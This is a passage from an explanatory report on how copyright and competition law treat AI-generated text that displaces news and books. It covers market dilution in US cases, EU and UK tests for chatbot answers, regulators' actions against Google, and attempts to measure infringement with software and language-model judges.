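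Comparing B and C with the top row gives the displacement for each. The gap between the last two rows, which is the effect of the copied expression, is much harder to measure. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the average share who open the article and *d* is the difference in that share between the groups.

Telling C from no answer takes about 125 people in each group, because *p* is 0.225 and *d* is 0.15. Telling B from its safer rewrite takes about 16,000 in each group, because *p* is 0.115 and *d* is only 0.01.

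With only a few thousand people, the experiment would probably find no difference between B and the rewrite even if there was one. There will never be 32,000 people asking about Pell Creek's wells, so the experiment needs hundreds of stories. It would then measure the average effect of this kind of paraphrase on feature stories, and a judge would still have to decide whether the Courier's story is typical.

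## Market dilution: competing with a source without copying it

AI can also cost the Courier money with text that takes no wording or facts from its reporting. Suppose a marketing firm starts a website called *Pell Creek Today* and has a chatbot fill it with stories about road repairs, school board meetings and the weather, all based on public records and press releases. The site turns up in the same searches as the Courier, and a local garage moves half its advertising there because the site charges less.

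Copyright lawyers call this kind of loss market dilution. The theory is that a flood of AI-made works can harm the market for the works used in training, even if the new works copy nothing.

| What the reader gets instead of the Courier | Example | What it takes from the Courier's articles |
|---|---|---|
| The copied text | Output A | Expression |
| A summary | Output C | Facts |
| Another work of the same kind | A story in *Pell Creek Today* | Nothing, except through training |

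The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, also separates dilution from the harm that grounded answers do. Dilution is mostly an argument about training, while the report discusses retrieval under lost sales, because someone who gets what they need from a grounded answer won't pay for the original.

### The Copyright Office and Judge Chhabria

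The Office starts from the wording of the fourth factor, which covers any "effect" on the market for a work. It gives the example of romance novels. If thousands of AI-written ones go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI trained on, and they will have more trouble finding them. Music has a further problem because streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, so every play of an AI song leaves less for everyone else. The Office mentions a man charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. His case illustrates how the pool works but isn't evidence that listeners want AI music.

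The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", and its reports don't bind courts. A month later, Chhabria went further in *Kadrey*, predicting that dilution would often win the whole case for authors. He expected AI-generated books to do little harm to Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson or to Agatha Christie's novels, but he thought they could ruin the market for lesser-known biographies and keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

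The thirteen authors suing Meta lost anyway. They hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion, and one of their experts only briefly discussed reports of AI books flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted answers to four questions:

1. Can Llama write books like these, or will it be able to soon?
2. Would those books compete with the plaintiffs' books, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir?
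3. How many sales would they take, and is the number likely to grow?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers couldn't copy the plaintiffs' books?

Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period soon after Llama 3 came out. The authors offered no data in reply. Chhabria wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to trial if they had offered any evidence a jury could use to find dilution.

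### Tracing the loss back to the copying

The argument has four steps:

1. Training on copyrighted works makes a model better at writing works of the same kind.
2. People use the model to produce such works cheaply and in huge numbers.
3. Some readers buy those works instead of the ones the model trained on.
4. The copying therefore costs authors sales, and the fourth factor should count the loss.

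The hardest thing to prove is that the copying caused the loss. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world whose language models never trained on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. Suppose the Courier has 900 subscribers, but would have 930 if models had trained only on licensed and public-domain text, and 1,000 if there were no AI. It has lost 100 subscribers to AI, but only 30 of them because of the unlicensed copying, and nobody can observe the 930 needed to calculate that smaller loss.

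Removing the Courier's articles alone also wouldn't noticeably change a model trained on billions of texts. The argument works only if a court imagines removing everyone's copyrighted work at once. Courts have a reason to do this under *Campbell*, which has them consider the effect of widespread conduct like the defendant's.

The book authors suing OpenAI have a related difficulty. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues under the first factor that OpenAI didn't need their books, because it could have built a working model without them. But if a model trained without the books would write equally good novels, AI novels would have flooded the market anyway. The authors can answer that a model can recommend a park without training on *A Game of Thrones*, but needs to train on good novels to write one. That is plausible, and Chhabria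 saw plenty of evidence that books help models write long texts, but the authors would still have to show how much worse the AI novels would have been without their books.

### Schoolchildren and other objections

**Human writers compete in the same way.** Two days before Chhabria ruled, Judge Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz*. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), he assumed the authors were right that training would cause an explosion of competing works, including rival summaries of real events. He gave this no weight, so better sales data probably wouldn't have changed his mind. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce more competitors. Copyright law, he reasoned, exists to encourage original works, "not to protect authors against competition". The U.S. Copyright Office, in its case summary *Bartz v. Anthropic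 PBC*, says the court "declined to recognize" this harm.

Chhabria called the comparison inapt because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. The Copyright Office adds that a student can't copy a whole library for self-education and must buy or borrow the books. That is a good point about piracy but a weak one about dilution, because a developer who bought one copy of every book could flood the market with just as many new ones.

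The judges disagree about whether this kind of competition ever counted. Chhabria thinks it always did, but that courts could ignore a single similar novel because it takes so few sales. Alsup thinks it never counted, so on his view it doesn't matter how many novels compete.

Copyright doesn't protect style or genre, and an AI romance novel may take only its genre from an earlier one. Supporters of the market dilution theory reply that they object to the developer copying whole books, not to the use of the genre. Under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider how excusing that copying would affect the market for the books. A thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland also compete with her, but they have made no copies for a court to excuse.

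This reply is weaker in New York because of *Google Books*. Google also copied whole books, and Judge Leval still refused to count a lost sale against it when a student needed only a date from one of them. A sale lost to another novel in the same genre looks similar, because that reader also gets nothing the first author owns. Chhabria distinguished *Google Books* elsewhere in his opinion, because Google's search would work just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas a model needs good writing to learn from. That is true, but it concerns what the copier gains, and Leval's reasoning was about what the reader gets.

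Authors Alliance told the Copyright Office that it could think of no fair use case that treated market harm as broadly as the dilution theory does. Chhabria accepted that the issue was new, but said that no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works and that judges can't "stick their heads in the sand". Because he ruled for Meta, he didn't need the theory to decide the case, so other judges may give it less weight.

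### Dilution in the 2026 briefs

Market dilution, the theory that Chhabria said got "lip service" in *Kadrey*, is now central to the authors' case against OpenAI. Their lawyers say that AI-generated content is diluting the market for books "across the board". They answer Alsup by arguing that language models "are not children learning how to read and write".

They also say that OpenAI meant to compete. Tarun Gogineni, whom the company hired to improve its models' writing, posted in 2025 that his "research mission" was to have a model write the last two books of George R.R. Martin's series. Martin was already suing OpenAI. The posts are good evidence of what one senior employee wanted, but not good evidence that Martin's readers would buy the result. The posts may matter more to the first factor, because Chhabria noted that a model designed to produce competing works would have a weaker claim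 to be transformative.

OpenAI's argument that the law counts only demand for a publisher's expression would also rule out dilution. According to Rijo, several of the 20 supporting briefs that OpenAI quoted in October attack the dilution theory directly. The United States (2026) says in its filing that publications, including The New York Times, use language models for journalism. If so, some of the AI-assisted text now competing for readers comes from publishers.

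### Graduate writers against AI

The best evidence that AI can write prose readers would choose comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They ran the experiment as follows:

1. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 a passage. Each passage ran to at most 450 words and imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang.
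2. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain.
3. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as ebooks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, meaning that they trained the finished model further on those texts.
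4. Judges compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means judges favoured the AI passages, and one below 1 means they favoured the human ones.

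| Judges and question | Odds ratio, prompted models | Odds ratio, fine-tuned models | Chance of choosing the fine-tuned passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, on style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Writers, on quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, on style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, on quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences sound stronger than they were. A ratio of 8.16 here means the writers chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one. The reversal was still large. Trained writers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions, but they preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning.

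The fine-tuned models did this without repeating the books. Their passages overlapped little with the authors' originals, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that 131 general readers preferred the AI text both with and without fine-tuning. The experts chose the human text in 82.7 percent of cases with prompting alone, but chose the AI text in 62 percent after fine-tuning. This is weak confirmation, because the same 28 writers took part. When the researchers told them which passages were AI-written, many said they no longer trusted their own judgment.

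Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison understates the cost of producing a novel with AI, because the $81 covers only raw text that someone still has to turn into a coherent novel. But all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help.

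### From blind preference to sales

The experiment largely answers Chhabria's question about whether models can write competing prose. It also supports the claim that training on an author's books makes a model better at producing work that competes with that author's. But the researchers fine-tuned on one author at a time, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about general training on millions of texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general model has a stronger claim to fair use.

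Their experiment doesn't show that famous authors are less safe than Chhabria assumed, although they suggest this too. The human passages were graduate students' imitations of Atwood, so no judge had to choose between a real Atwood passage and an AI version. A reader who prefers the AI's imitation to a student's may still want Atwood's next novel.

Buyers also see an author's name on the cover, which the judges didn't, and the researchers can't say whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they were labeled. Labels might be hard to enforce, because the detection program Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Labeled AI books could still sell on price, since some people will accept a slightly worse thriller for a dollar. And readers who prefer the AI passage may buy both books, in which case the human author doesn't lose a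 sale.

The authors' brief cites some research on actual book sales, though the figure for AI's share of new books is missing from the public version. The research found a surge of new books after ChatGPT appeared, with AI-generated ones near the top of Amazon's Kindle rankings in many genres. One study reports a "depressive effect" on sales of human-authored books. As a category, books without AI text sold worse than they had before the surge.

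That is closer to what Chhabria asked for than anything the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered, but sales of books without AI text can fall even if no author loses readers. If 100 novelists each sell 1,000 copies and 20 of them start writing with AI, those sales fall from 100,000 to 80,000, although every novelist sells as many copies as before. The finding also can't show how many of the AI books would exist if the models had trained only on licensed text.

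### Cheap news

The evidence on news is thinner. In September 2025 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company disclose how its models help fake news outlets known as "pink slime" sites. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025), the newspapers said these sites had proliferated since generative AI arrived and were taking traffic and revenue from reputable publishers. The newspapers were requesting evidence, so the filing doesn't show how much revenue the sites took.

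The sites' low costs are easier to establish. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the price of generating 100,000 words at $3. At that rate, a 200-word news item costs 0.6 cents and a million of them cost $6,000, so one reporter's salary would pay for several million.

But writing is only part of what news costs. *Pell Creek Today* could publish a thousand stories for $6, but it couldn't report the nitrate in Ruth Calloway's water unless somebody tested the wells. AI competes most easily with a newspaper's routine stories, which anyone can write from a press release. Those stories may still matter to the investigation if the advertising beside them helps pay for the tests.

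## Tests used in the European Union and Britain

Every legal test described so far comes from the United States, where a judge can excuse almost any kind of copying after weighing the four fair use factors. The European Union and Britain have no such general defence. Their laws list the kinds of copying that need no permission, such as quotation, and any other unlicensed copying infringes, however new its purpose. European lawyers therefore argue about whether an AI answer copies anything protected and, if it does, whether a listed exception covers it, and they spend little time on whether the answer is transformative.

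### The press publishers' right

EU law also gives newspapers a right separate from the copyright in each article. Under Article 15 of a 2019 copyright directive, a publisher established in the EU can refuse or license the online use of its publications by internet companies. The right lasts two years and doesn't cover links, private use by individuals, or "individual words or very short extracts".

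The directive sets no word limit for the short extracts it exempts from the publishers' right. But under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, countries should interpret the exemption in a way that keeps the right effective. Publishers needed that protection because many people read only the headline and one sentence of a story. French lawmakers wrote the idea into their statute, under which the exemption no longer applies when an extract replaces the publication or spares the reader from consulting it.

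A court could therefore consider an extract's length, which overlap software can measure, or its effect on readers. The French rule is closer to asking whether an extract replaces its source. Even in France, though, the effect on readers matters only if an extract has been taken, and an answer that states the facts in new words arguably contains none.

In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that grounded answers fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase within very short extracts. This argument would clear output B if a court counted only shared runs of words, since B's longest run is six words. But B borrows a few words at a time over 200 words, along with two images, and the recital gives a court good reason to look at the total.

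### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering how Article 15 applies to chatbots. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising and have no paywall. It sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, claiming infringement of the press publishers' right rather than copyright.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023, one of the company's sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When someone later asked Gemini to summarize the article, it described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins, none of which was in the article.

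In April 2025 the Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, which amount to these:

- Does training a model on press articles count as reproducing them?
- If so, does the EU's exception for text and data mining allow it? The exception lets software analyse works that the user can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out.
- Does a chatbot's answer reproduce the article?
- Does the answer make the article available to the public?

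The court heard the case in March 2026 as a Grand Chamber, the larger panel it uses for important cases. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an opinion. An Advocate General gives the judges independent advice, which they don't have to follow. The judges have only begun deliberating.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

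His main advice concerns the answers. The press publishers' right protects an article's form of expression and not the facts it reports. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press release, sets out how a grounded answer could still infringe:

- **Access:** the chatbot reached the article by getting round an effective barrier, such as a paywall.
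- **Expression:** the answer reuses the article's form of expression recognizably, to the point that the reader no longer needs to open the article.

The part about expression combines similarity and replacement, which US courts examine separately. An answer that gives all the facts in a new form is lawful even if nobody opens the article afterwards. An answer with one recognizable phrase is also lawful if readers still need the article for the rest. A chatbot generally infringes the publisher's separate right over making articles available only when its answers systematically reuse recognizable expression in a way that replaces the articles.

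Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented Szpunar's opinion as a loss for Google, which is partly right. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have silently agreed to their reuse. According to Rijo, he also said that paraphrasing doesn't by itself make an answer safe. But he thought that Like Company's example probably didn't infringe, which makes sense. Gemini could hardly have taken its description of the pool from an article that didn't mention one, so under this test an answer's mistakes can protect the company that produced it.

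Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent the copying. He thought Google seemed to have taken suitable steps.

The opinion has weaknesses that the judges may need to fix. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had already urged caution in May and called the Hungarian court's request problematic. The law professor Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. Google disputes the opinion's only traffic figure, which is a weakness because the test depends on whether readers still need the article. A randomized experiment like Agarwal and Sen's could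 provide the missing evidence, but a small publisher in a Hungarian court is unlikely to pay for one.

Szpunar returned to the press publishers' right on 19 November, in a case about a Belgian law on payments to publishers. In his view, an internet company that reuses an article the publisher has already put online performs a separate act, which the right covers (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He added that the publisher must stay free to refuse.

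### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has dealt with text that a model repeats from memory. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple requests were enough to make ChatGPT produce them largely word for word. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour, for these reasons:

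1. The models contained the lyrics. The court treated words that a simple prompt can bring back as copies, even though the model stores them as numerical parameters.
2. The text and data mining exception didn't cover those copies. It allows copying in order to analyse a work, which doesn't interfere with the owner's income, but a model that can recite a song has kept the song itself.
3. ChatGPT's answers infringed as well, and OpenAI was responsible for them. The users had only asked for the lyrics.

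OpenAI had argued that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store particular texts. Bonadio and Guadamuz take a similar view of training. A model can learn patterns from most texts and still memorize a few, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Popular lyrics are probably among the memorized texts, as Harry Potter was for the Llama models.

The judgment could still be appealed when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling. If other courts follow it, producing output A from the model's memory would infringe twice, once by storing the Courier's text and once by showing it. The ruling would help the Courier much less with outputs B and C if the system wrote them from a page it had just fetched.

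### The three-step test

International treaties limit the exceptions that a country can write into its copyright law. The limit dates from a 1967 revision of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and EU law repeats it. An exception must pass three steps:

1. It applies only in certain special cases.
2. It doesn't conflict with a normal exploitation of the work.
3. It doesn't unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the owner.

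"Normal exploitation" means the ways owners ordinarily make money from a work. A World Trade Organization panel explained the second step in 2000, after the EU complained that American bars, restaurants and shops could play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that an exception fails if the uses it allows compete economically with the owners' normal ways of making money and deprive them of significant income. It accepted a narrow rule for businesses with ordinary home equipment but rejected a wider one that covered most bars and restaurants.

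The test usually applies to a whole exception rather than a single use, so it resembles *Campbell*'s question about what would happen if everyone did the same. It also raises the same difficulty over licence fees. If selling AI licences is a normal way to exploit an article, almost any exception for AI companies conflicts with that normal exploitation.

Szpunar applied the three steps to training and found no obstacle. According to Schrepel, Szpunar's premises include that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar also wrote that copyright doesn't protect against competition as such, which is close to Judge Alsup's reason for rejecting market dilution. He warned that some of his views on training were provisional, so the question remains open in Europe.

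The test is less favorable to grounded answers. If an exception let chatbots answer every question about the news with newspapers' own sentences, those answers would compete directly with the newspapers' source of income. This gives courts another reason to interpret "very short extracts" narrowly.

### Fair dealing in Britain

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and chose not to adopt the press publishers' right, so a British newspaper must rely on ordinary copyright. It must show that the copier took a "substantial part" of the article, which depends more on the importance of the copied material than on its length.

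In Britain, a copier accused of infringement can plead fair dealing, but only for a listed purpose such as criticism, review, quotation, reporting current events, parody or non-commercial research. Most written uses also need a "sufficient acknowledgement", which generally means identifying the work and its author.

The leading case on fairness involved a politician's private notes. Paddy Ashdown, then leader of the Liberal Democrats, wrote a minute of a 1997 meeting with Prime Minister Tony Blair about cooperation between their parties. He planned to use it in his memoirs. In 1999 the *Sunday Telegraph* obtained a copy and quoted substantial parts of it. In *Ashdown v. Telegraph Group* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered these questions:

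- Does the use compete commercially with the owner's own exploitation of the work? This matters most.
- Has the owner already published the work?
- How much did the copier take, and how important was it?

All of them counted against the newspaper. It had used an unpublished minute to sell papers, which reduced the value of Ashdown's memoirs. The right to free speech allowed it to report what the minute revealed, but doing so seldom required quoting so many of his words.

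The question about competition resembles the US question about market harm. In Britain, though, a use with a new purpose can fail before a judge reaches that question, because the purpose must be on the list of permitted purposes.

In 2010 the High Court in London ruled against Meltwater, the news-monitoring service that lost in New York. It held that sending paying clients reports with extracts from news stories didn't count as reporting current events, because the reports were tailored to each client and weren't meant for the public. The same objection could apply to a chatbot's answer to one person's question.

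### Outputs B and C in three legal systems

Article 15 protects only publishers in the EU, so suppose that the Courier is first a Hungarian newspaper and then an English one.

| | United States | EU, if the judges follow Szpunar | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (close paraphrase) | Could go either way on copying, then fair use | Depends on how closely the judges link expression to replacement | Probably infringes if B took a substantial part |
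| C (three facts and a link) | The text is almost certainly lawful | The text is lawful | The text is lawful |
| The copy fetched to write C | OpenAI must show fair use | Probably lawful unless the system got round a barrier | Needs a specific exception |

B is hard to judge in the EU because it meets both conditions, but meeting one may have little to do with meeting the other. The drain, the kettle and the order are recognizably the Courier's. Many readers of B won't need the article, mainly because B gives them the facts. In the invented figures, the copied expression accounted for only ten of the readers B displaced.

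Szpunar's wording suggests that the reuse of expression must itself make the article unnecessary. On that strict reading, B is probably lawful. On a looser reading, B infringes because it replaces the article and contains recognizable expression from it. The looser reading is easier to apply, since no court will have a safer rewrite for comparison.

B would be harder to defend under British law than in the US, where a judge could still excuse it because it took little and did little harm. The drain image is original and memorable, so a British judge could well call it part of a substantial taking. A fair dealing defence would then probably fail, because B competes with the Courier for the same readers and calls its source only "the local paper" without naming the reporter. The small amount B took and the article's earlier publication would count in its favour, but they wouldn't make up for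 the missing acknowledgement.

Answer C restates facts in new words, so it needs no copyright exception. The French rule about sparing the reader from consulting the publication doesn't apply either, because C shares at most two consecutive words with it.

A Hungarian Courier with an open website would probably have no claim over the copy the system fetched to write C, but one with a paywall might have a good claim if the system had bypassed it. British law has no text-mining exception for commercial use, so the AI company would have to rely on something else, such as the exception for temporary copies that form part of a technical process.

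### Competition regulators

In the invented figures, the Courier still loses 150 readers because of C, and none of these laws gives the paper a remedy for that loss. A competition regulator can act on such a loss without deciding whether anyone copied anything. It considers whether a powerful company treats the businesses that depend on it unfairly.

The main complaint about Google is that publishers can't realistically refuse to let its chatbot use their articles. Szpunar wrote that publishers who can block chatbots are in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel points out that the same opinion undermines this, since Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, and blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A newspaper that disappears from Google may lose most of its readers, while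 the chatbot can use another newspaper instead. Schrepel is probably right about routine news, but a newspaper with an exclusive investigation has more power until other sites repeat its findings.

In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly because Google had used publishers' content for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without telling them.

Britain has gone further on AI search. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules of conduct for technology companies it has designated as powerful, and it designated Google's search business in October 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking. The order also requires clearer attribution, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer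 AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer the opt-out controls worldwide.

The CMA then imposed requirements on fair ranking and on letting users move their search data (Telecompaper, *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*). In late October, it was still analysing responses to a further proposal on user choice (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

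The opt-out lets publishers refuse without losing their place in search, which addresses the weakness Schrepel identified. It may not bring readers back. If the Courier opts out but a regional news site has already repeated its findings, Google can write much the same 40 words from that site, and the Courier would lose the link as well as the readers. Opting out works better if many publishers do it together or if the story isn't available elsewhere.

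The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 into whether Google abuses its position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and without letting them refuse unless they give up search traffic. Schrepel still described it as an investigation in mid-November 2026.

Xu and colleagues collected some evidence that bears on that question. At least half of the pages cited in Overviews carry display advertising, which earns nothing when nobody clicks through, while Google's own advertisements still appear beside the Overviews. The Commission can fine Google up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct, even if every Overview is in Google's own words.

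## Combining the measures into one assessment

A competition regulator can deal with Google's Overviews as a group, but a judge in a copyright case has to decide about particular texts. The judge might have word counts, faithfulness scores and click data for the same answer, but even properly combined, these measures may not be enough to decide the case.

Each of the main legal questions does have a measure fairly close to it.

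| Legal question | Nearest measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer take protected expression? | Overlap, plus a score for shared order | Copied wording and a copied sequence | Whether the shared part is original, and images in new words |
| Is the purpose new? | A classification of what users wanted | Whether they came for a fact, the whole story or a comparison | How broadly to describe the purpose |
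| Did the answer show too much? | Share of the source that appears in the answer | Quantity | The importance of that part |
| Did it harm the market? | Displacement | Readers the answer kept away | Which lost readers count in law, and licence fees |

Faithfulness and attribution accuracy aren't in the table because none of these questions is about whether an answer is correct. They matter more for trademark claims and for the acknowledgement that British law requires.

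The gap in the third row is an old one. A small share of a report can be the part that readers wanted. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) recounts a case over summaries of brokerage reports that the Second Circuit decided in 1977, in which the trial judge called the copying "substantial in quality, and absolutely, if not relatively, substantial in quantity".

### A procedure for one newspaper

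Suppose a court appoints a neutral expert to assess what one chatbot does with one newspaper's articles. The expert could work like this:

1. **Sample real questions.** Draw 1,000 answers at random from conversations in which the chatbot fetched one of the newspaper's pages. Draw a separate sample of answers that it wrote from memory.
2. **Remove the unprotected facts.** Two editors who work for neither side list what each reporter invented or chose, such as an image or an unusual order. They leave out names, figures, events and stock phrases.
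3. **Score the similarity.** Software counts copied wording. Two other people check how many of the listed elements the answer reuses, in any words, and whether it follows the article's order.
4. **Verify the claims and citations.** Separate labels mark claims that come from other sources and criticism that comes from the answer itself.
5. **Classify what the user wanted.** The choices are a single fact, the whole story, something to read, or a judgment of the reporting.
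6. **Estimate displacement by random assignment.** Follow Agarwal and Sen's method, and include a rewrite without the listed elements.

The choice of sample determines what the case is about. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and at one hearing the judge said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A random sample would give both sides the same categories to argue about. If 5 percent of the 1,000 answers were close paraphrases like B, the true rate would probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 percent.

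Removing the facts is the hardest step. Judges already do it by hand for news, and *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes a similar step for computer programs, taken from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The editors should finish their list before they see any answers, because a detail looks more distinctive once somebody has copied it. The people who check the answers shouldn't know that an AI wrote them, because people are more likely to find copying when they think a text is by an AI.

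### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the procedure to the four answers about Pell Creek. The order score for D and the displacement figures are invented.

| | A (verbatim) | B (close paraphrase) | C (three facts and a link) | D (comparison and criticism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run, in words | 240 | 6 at most | 2 | 30 |
| Shared order, from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.2 |
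| The reporter's two images reused | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims the sources support | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| What the user wanted | The whole story | The whole story | A fact | A judgment of the reporting |
| Displacement | 70% | 63% | 50% | 55% |
| Probable result in a US court | Infringes | Uncertain | Lawful text | Quotation is fair use |

C gets a perfect score for copying the article's order, although it is almost certainly lawful. It has only three facts, which would fall into that order by chance one time in six. By chance, B's six facts would match the article's order as closely as they do about one time in 120. An expert should report these odds with the score and ignore the score for very short answers.

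Longest run also makes D look worse than B, and displacement is high even for C.

Averaging the rows doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking depends on whether the average includes the images, the one row that editors made by deciding what the reporter had invented. Suppose the expert divides the longest run by 240 and the images by 2, then averages both with displacement. B scores 0.55 and D scores 0.39, which seems about right. Without the images, B scores 0.33 and D scores 0.34, so D looks slightly worse.

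### Language models as judges

Editors can't read millions of answers, so researchers have tried to automate their part of the work. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the problem, noted that people releasing copyrighted text had relied on rough guesses about what was fair, such as runs of five or 11 words, or several pages. It called for filters that work on meaning as well as wording, and warned that fair use doctrine was "murky and evolving".

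*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison for images. One model breaks both pictures into elements such as composition and color, and another removes whatever copyright probably doesn't cover. Three copies of GPT-4o then score the similarity of the rest, read one another's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds, after which a final model gives the verdict.

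This system matched the researchers' own labels on 92 percent of cartoon images and 93 percent of artworks, but on only 76 percent of a general set of 4,000 images. People had scored the similarity of the images in that set from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or more as infringing.

The 76 percent is barely better than the roughly 73 percent a program would have scored by always answering "no". The weakest rival methods labelled almost every image as infringing and were right about 27 percent of the time, so roughly 27 percent of the set must have counted as infringing. The labels also record how similar two pictures look to people, which isn't a legal finding. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own labels.

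The nearest equivalent for text is PSALM, which Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) describe in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. It gives GPT-5-nano detailed instructions for comparing two passages of fiction on six points, including narrative voice, plot and character. Four more checks cover possible reasons to excuse the similarity, such as parody or quotation.

Scharrenberg and Sun tested these ten checks on 50 pairs of texts they had prepared to represent known levels of similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, every check came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the model can follow the instructions, but weak evidence about infringement, because the researchers decided the right answers themselves and most lawsuits concern pairs that fall between the levels. The researchers say legal experts still need to check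 whether the scores match findings of infringement.

PSALM would also need changes before anyone used it on news. It counts unprotected style towards infringement, and the "plot" of a news story is mostly fact, so C might score high just for reporting the same events as the Courier.

Language models are better at judging whether an answer is correct. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the models that graded most like people had kappa scores between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.80 between people. But they were checking accuracy, which is closer to checking faithfulness than to deciding whether an answer infringes.

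The best test of a combined assessment would use decided court cases. *MelodySim* (2025) describes a collection of music from 116 cases. Courts rejected the claim in 66 and found infringement in 32, and the other 18 settled. Even with this collection, a program that rejected every claim would be right in about two-thirds of the decided cases. Nobody has a comparable collection for AI answers about news, where judges have made only a few early rulings on summaries.

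Other researchers ask models to predict the result of a whole case. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports growing accuracy, including in a study where GPT-4o read the facts of real cases and machine-written arguments for both sides. These methods probably work best where courts have already decided many similar disputes, such as the Chinese private lending cases in another study it covers.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy influenced professional judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Although some people would prefer the model, a strict rule-follower may be a poor choice for judging fair use. The Supreme Court calls fair use an "equitable rule of reason", which lets judges depart from a rigid rule when it would stifle creativity. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and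 newer models may behave differently.

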